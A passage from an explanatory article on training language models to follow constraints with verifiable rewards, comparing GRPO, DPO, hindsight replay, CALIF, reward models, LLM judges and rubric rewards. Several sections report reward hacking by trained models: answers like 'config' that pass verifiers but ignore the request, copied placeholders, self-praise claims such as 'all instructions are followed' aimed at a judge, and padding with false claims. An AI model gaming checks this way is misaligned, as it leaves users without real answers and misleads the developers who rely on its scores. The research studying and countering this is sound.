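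Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two. With more constraints, two answers are less likely to earn the same reward, which may give the model more to learn from. Within each constraint type, training on number ranges that extended beyond the test's worked as well as training on the test's own ranges, and often better.

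Pyatkin and colleagues also left out one category of constraint at a time. Leaving out length or keywords lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter case or format barely mattered. The small effect of the last two isn't strong evidence of carry-over, because the model already passed 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints before training.

GRPO also beat DPO on the same prompts, with the same verifiers and starting model. It scored 89.7% on IFEval, compared with 79.7% for DPO, but the gap on IFBench was small, at 30.6% to 29.3%. To make pairs for DPO, Pyatkin and colleagues needed prompts that at least one of five other models had answered perfectly, and 54% of the perfect answers were to prompts with a single constraint. GRPO doesn't need a perfect answer in advance, so it can use harder prompts. This may be why the main run reached 44.6% on IFBench.

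*IFDECORATOR* reports similar results. Qwen2.5 7B wrote 64 answers per prompt, and training it on those answers, with either DPO or fine-tuning on the passing ones, left its IFEval score at about 72%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 83.7%. DPO needs both a passing and a failing answer to a prompt, and only 20% of the prompts had both.

Tülu's scores fell on two tests of other abilities. It lost only about a point on GSM8K, which tests school math, but dropped from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares answers to general requests.

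### When no answer passes

Some developers give a reward of 1 for meeting every constraint and 0 for anything else. If every answer in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Suppose a model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of five constraints. It would meet all of them in 3% of its answers, so 83% of groups of six answers would contain no success.

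Rewarding the share of constraints met avoids most of these ties, but the reward doesn't show which constraint failed. In the photosynthesis example, B and C make different mistakes but get the same reward.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, change the prompt to fit the answer. Their method, hindsight instruction replay, works as follows:

1. The model writes six answers to a prompt, with a reward of 1 only for meeting every constraint.
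2. The software picks two of the failed answers.
3. It deletes from the prompt the constraints that each answer broke.
4. It adds each answer to the training batch again, with the shortened prompt and a reward of 1.

For answer B, the shortened prompt asks for three paragraphs and the word "chlorophyll" but has no word limit. The same text therefore scores 0 with the limit and 1 without it, which isolates the constraint the model broke. Lambert and colleagues made similar pairs by relaxing a constraint.

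Early in training, to add variety, the software gives priority to failed answers in which the model was uncertain about many tokens. Later it gives more weight to answers that met most of their constraints.

| Model and test | Before | All-or-nothing reward | Share of constraints met | Hindsight replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 71.2% | 77.6% | 79.1% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFBench | 23.8% | 25.3% | 26.6% | 30.4% |
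| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 72.6% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFBench | 26.2% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, IFEval | 83.4% | 85.0% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, IFBench | 29.9% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.5% |

When Zhang and colleagues picked the failed answers at random, about half of the IFBench gain over the share-based reward remained, so the choice of answers seems to matter about as much as the relabeling.

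A simpler remedy is to remove prompts that are too hard. *IFDECORATOR* keeps only prompts that a model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Keeping the hardest prompts as well lowered the IFEval score of Qwen2.5 7B from 83.7% to 79.1%.

Relabeling can also reward a useless answer. An answer that contains "chlorophyll" but explains nothing gets full marks, even though the shortened prompt still asks for an explanation of photosynthesis.

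### Passing without answering

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that verifier rewards in general can lead to reward hacking. Verifiers don't check whether a response does what the user asked, so a model trained on these rewards can learn to meet the constraints and neglect the request.

They first looked for the problem in leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated answers to IFBench's requests, with and without the constraints, on a scale from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The verifier passed this answer, though a full explanation containing exactly five numbers could also have passed.

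Models that met more constraints tended to have lower quality scores, and those that met the most constraints also lost the most quality when the constraints were added. Artificial Analysis measures instruction-following with IFBench's constraint score alone, so it can rank a model that neglects requests above one that answers them.

Some of the lost quality comes from the constraints themselves rather than from reward hacking. Even the best possible tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be worse than an ordinary recipe. The judges rated each answer against the request without the constraint, so they couldn't allow for this.

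Yoon and colleagues also compared three OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. All three met more constraints afterward but scored lower on quality. The training also included other tasks, so the constraint verifiers may not be the only cause of these changes.

Their own training runs are better evidence. They trained Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, each with and without thinking, and Tülu 3 8B, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints. Averaged over the five set-ups, the IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. These are two of the trained models' answers that passed:

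- A user asked what a Python function does, with no word repeated more than five times. The whole answer was "config".
- A user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list marked with "!?!?". The model listed the four names and defined none of them.

Average answer quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterward, and by 1.26 points on prompts it passed both times. The constraints can't explain the second drop, because the model had met them with better answers before training.

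LLM judges tend to favor long answers, and training cut Qwen3 1.7B's average answer from 485 tokens to 152, so the scores may somewhat exaggerate the decline. But at least some of the decline is real, since an answer like "config" is inadequate as an explanation.

This also casts some doubt on the gains that Pyatkin and colleagues reported, because quality fell most on constraints about words, where their model improved most on IFBench. They themselves found that GPT-4.1 gave higher grades to answers from before the training when it graded them against the request alone. One trained model answered a math problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over.

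### The term missing from the reward

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y an answer. The probability of the answer given both is:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms, the best answer is the one with the highest value of:

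log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term represents whether the answer meets the constraints, and the verifiers approximate it. The second is how likely the answer would be if the user had made the same request without constraints. The verifier reward omits the second term, so "config" and a proper explanation get the same reward.

To estimate the second term, Yoon and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model. They show it the request without the constraints and average the log-probability of the answer's tokens:

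ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ log p_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here |y| is the number of tokens. In one test, a user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Before training, Qwen3 1.7B gave a reasonable explanation with ℓ = −1.25, or a typical token probability of 29%. After training with verifiers, it wrote two sentences, the second of which was "Every sentence ends with an emoji." This answer had ℓ = −5.05, or about 0.6% per token.

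Averaging over tokens departs from Bayes' rule, which uses the total. If the first answer had 180 tokens and the second had 30, their totals would be −225 and −152, and the formula would favor the second answer, which is worse. The derivation shows that the reward is incomplete, but it doesn't justify using the average, which has to be judged by how well it works.

Rewarding a high average directly doesn't work, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3 1.7B, answers grew to 1,677 tokens on average and became so repetitive that quality fell to 1.91.

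### A bonus with an upper limit

Their solution, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes two answers to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. The value of ℓ for the first answer is the lower bound, and the value for the second is the upper bound. The reward then depends on where a new answer falls:

- Below the range, the answer keeps its verifier reward but gets no bonus, because it may answer the request less well than the starting model did.
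- Within the range, it gets its verifier reward plus 0.1, as long as it met at least one constraint.
- Above the range, it gets nothing, because text that predictable may be repetitive.

In the emoji example, suppose that the lower bound is −1.25 and the upper bound is −0.60. If all three of these answers met the constraint, their rewards would be:

| Answer | ℓ | Verifier reward | CALIF reward |
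|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, from the model trained with verifiers alone | −5.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Full explanation, from the model trained with CALIF | −0.84 | 1 | 1.1 |
| One phrase repeated many times (invented for comparison) | −0.30 | 1 | 0 |

GRPO magnifies even a bonus of 0.1 when the verifier rewards are equal. If four answers all pass, the verifier rewards alone provide no training signal. If two of the four also earn the bonus, those two get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1.

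The results for Qwen3 1.7B show what each part contributes:

| Training | IFBench | Quality | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Verifiers with a strong KL penalty | 23.0% | 3.98 | not given |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

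A strong KL penalty preserved quality only by preventing nearly all of the improvement.

Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF raised the IFBench score from 27.0% to 34.6% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.6 compared with 4.5. Its gain was about 10 points smaller than the 18 points gained with verifiers alone. That is a large loss for a developer whose software needs an exact format, but it matters less if many of the extra passes with verifiers alone were answers like "config".

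The tradeoff usually seems worthwhile on tests that also grade how well a response fulfills the request. On three rubric-based tests, CALIF improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with verifiers alone did so in 14. Verifier-only training beat CALIF in four of the 45, all on format.

CALIF adds little computation, since it reuses the frozen copy that the KL penalty already requires. But it assumes that the starting model answers requests well, and a likely answer can be false. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so CALIF's effect on leading models is unknown.

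### Adding a reward model

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix the same problem by adding a learned reward model, like the one used for InstructGPT. If V is the verifier reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less;
- V if V is 0 or less.

An answer with V = 1 therefore gets 2 if the reward model scores it highly and 0.5 otherwise. But if there are three equally weighted constraints, an answer that meets only one and that the reward model scores poorly gets 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17, which is less than it would get for meeting none.

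The combined reward brought Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. But its IFBench score was only 30%, versus 44.6% with verifiers alone. CALIF reached 29.8% from the same starting model. The two runs differed in other ways, but both remedies lost most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints, which suggests that much of that gain came from neglecting the request.

The main drawback is that a second model, here with 8 billion parameters, has to score the answers during training. The model being trained can also learn to get high scores from it without giving better answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier research in which training too long against a learned reward model made answers worse according to a more accurate one.

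### Asking a judge about intent

*IFDECORATOR* adds an LLM judge to check whether an answer does what the user wanted. The answer earns a reward only if it passes both this check and the constraint checks. For example, if a user asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>, a model can satisfy a simple verifier by returning "<<title>>" itself, but the judge should reject that answer.

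To measure such tricks, the developers wrote separate test prompts designed to elicit them. Programs check the answers for four patterns: copied placeholders, lists of dummy items, pointless repetition and copied section markers. These results never affect the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading these checks. When the reward came from scripts alone, the share of test prompts on which Qwen2.5 7B used a trick peaked at 65.7%. The developers report that the judge reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

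The judge also lowered the IFEval score, from 90.0% to 83.7%. Some of the lost passes were presumably tricks, but the programs recognize only four patterns of trick and would miss any others.

The judge in the main runs had 32 billion parameters and had to read the answers as the model wrote them. A 7-billion-parameter judge also reduced the tricks, but the trained model's average on 12 tests of general ability fell by 2.3 points.

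Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a Qwen3 30B judge that rated quality. For Tülu 3 8B, the judge led to higher quality (5.43 vs. 5.23) but a lower IFBench score (26.9% vs. 29.8%). Qwen3 4B with thinking showed the same pattern. The quality comparison is biased toward the judge because the judge used the same grading prompt as the final evaluation.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward can cover both the request and soft constraints. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick this way and raised its score on their test from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its IFEval score hardly changed, rising from 89.9% to 90.0%.

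This approach needs the most preparation. Experts wrote thousands of rubrics to train a model that generates more. They also graded answers to about 19,000 prompts to train a judge, whose F1 score for agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728. At that score the judge still makes many mistakes, and the model it grades can learn to exploit them.

Llama 4 Maverick did this by adding claims like "all instructions are followed" to its answers. He and colleagues added two questions to every rubric, one about odd additions such as self-evaluation and one about whether the answer was complete. They say this fully solved the problem, but their only evidence is examples.

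They also found that an all-or-nothing reward worked better than rewarding the share of criteria met (58.1% versus 53.6%). Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on most of their tests. Llama 4 Maverick is much larger than their model, so it probably met every criterion often enough to learn from the stricter reward.

To measure the harm a biased judge can do, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3 4B on instruction-following prompts with a judge that gave extra reward for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. With a bonus for self-praise, the model's IFBench score fell from 31.7% to 23.7%, while training without the bonus raised it to 33.3%. The model started exploiting a preference for certain words after about 120 steps, but took about 480 to start exploiting self-praise, so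 a short test run could miss the problem. The bonus was deliberately large, so an ordinary judge's biases would probably do less harm.

Even an accurate judge can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions. In the medical runs, when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS 120B, a better but more expensive judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

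The better judge didn't solve the problem. The three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so the model could raise its score by adding material whether or not it was true.

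Training with verifiers alone shortened answers, while training with these rubrics lengthened them and added false claims. A rubric can penalize padding and errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing everything an answer should avoid is much harder than listing everything it should include. *RubricArmor* describes one method that repairs faulty rubrics before training and another that drops random criteria at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.
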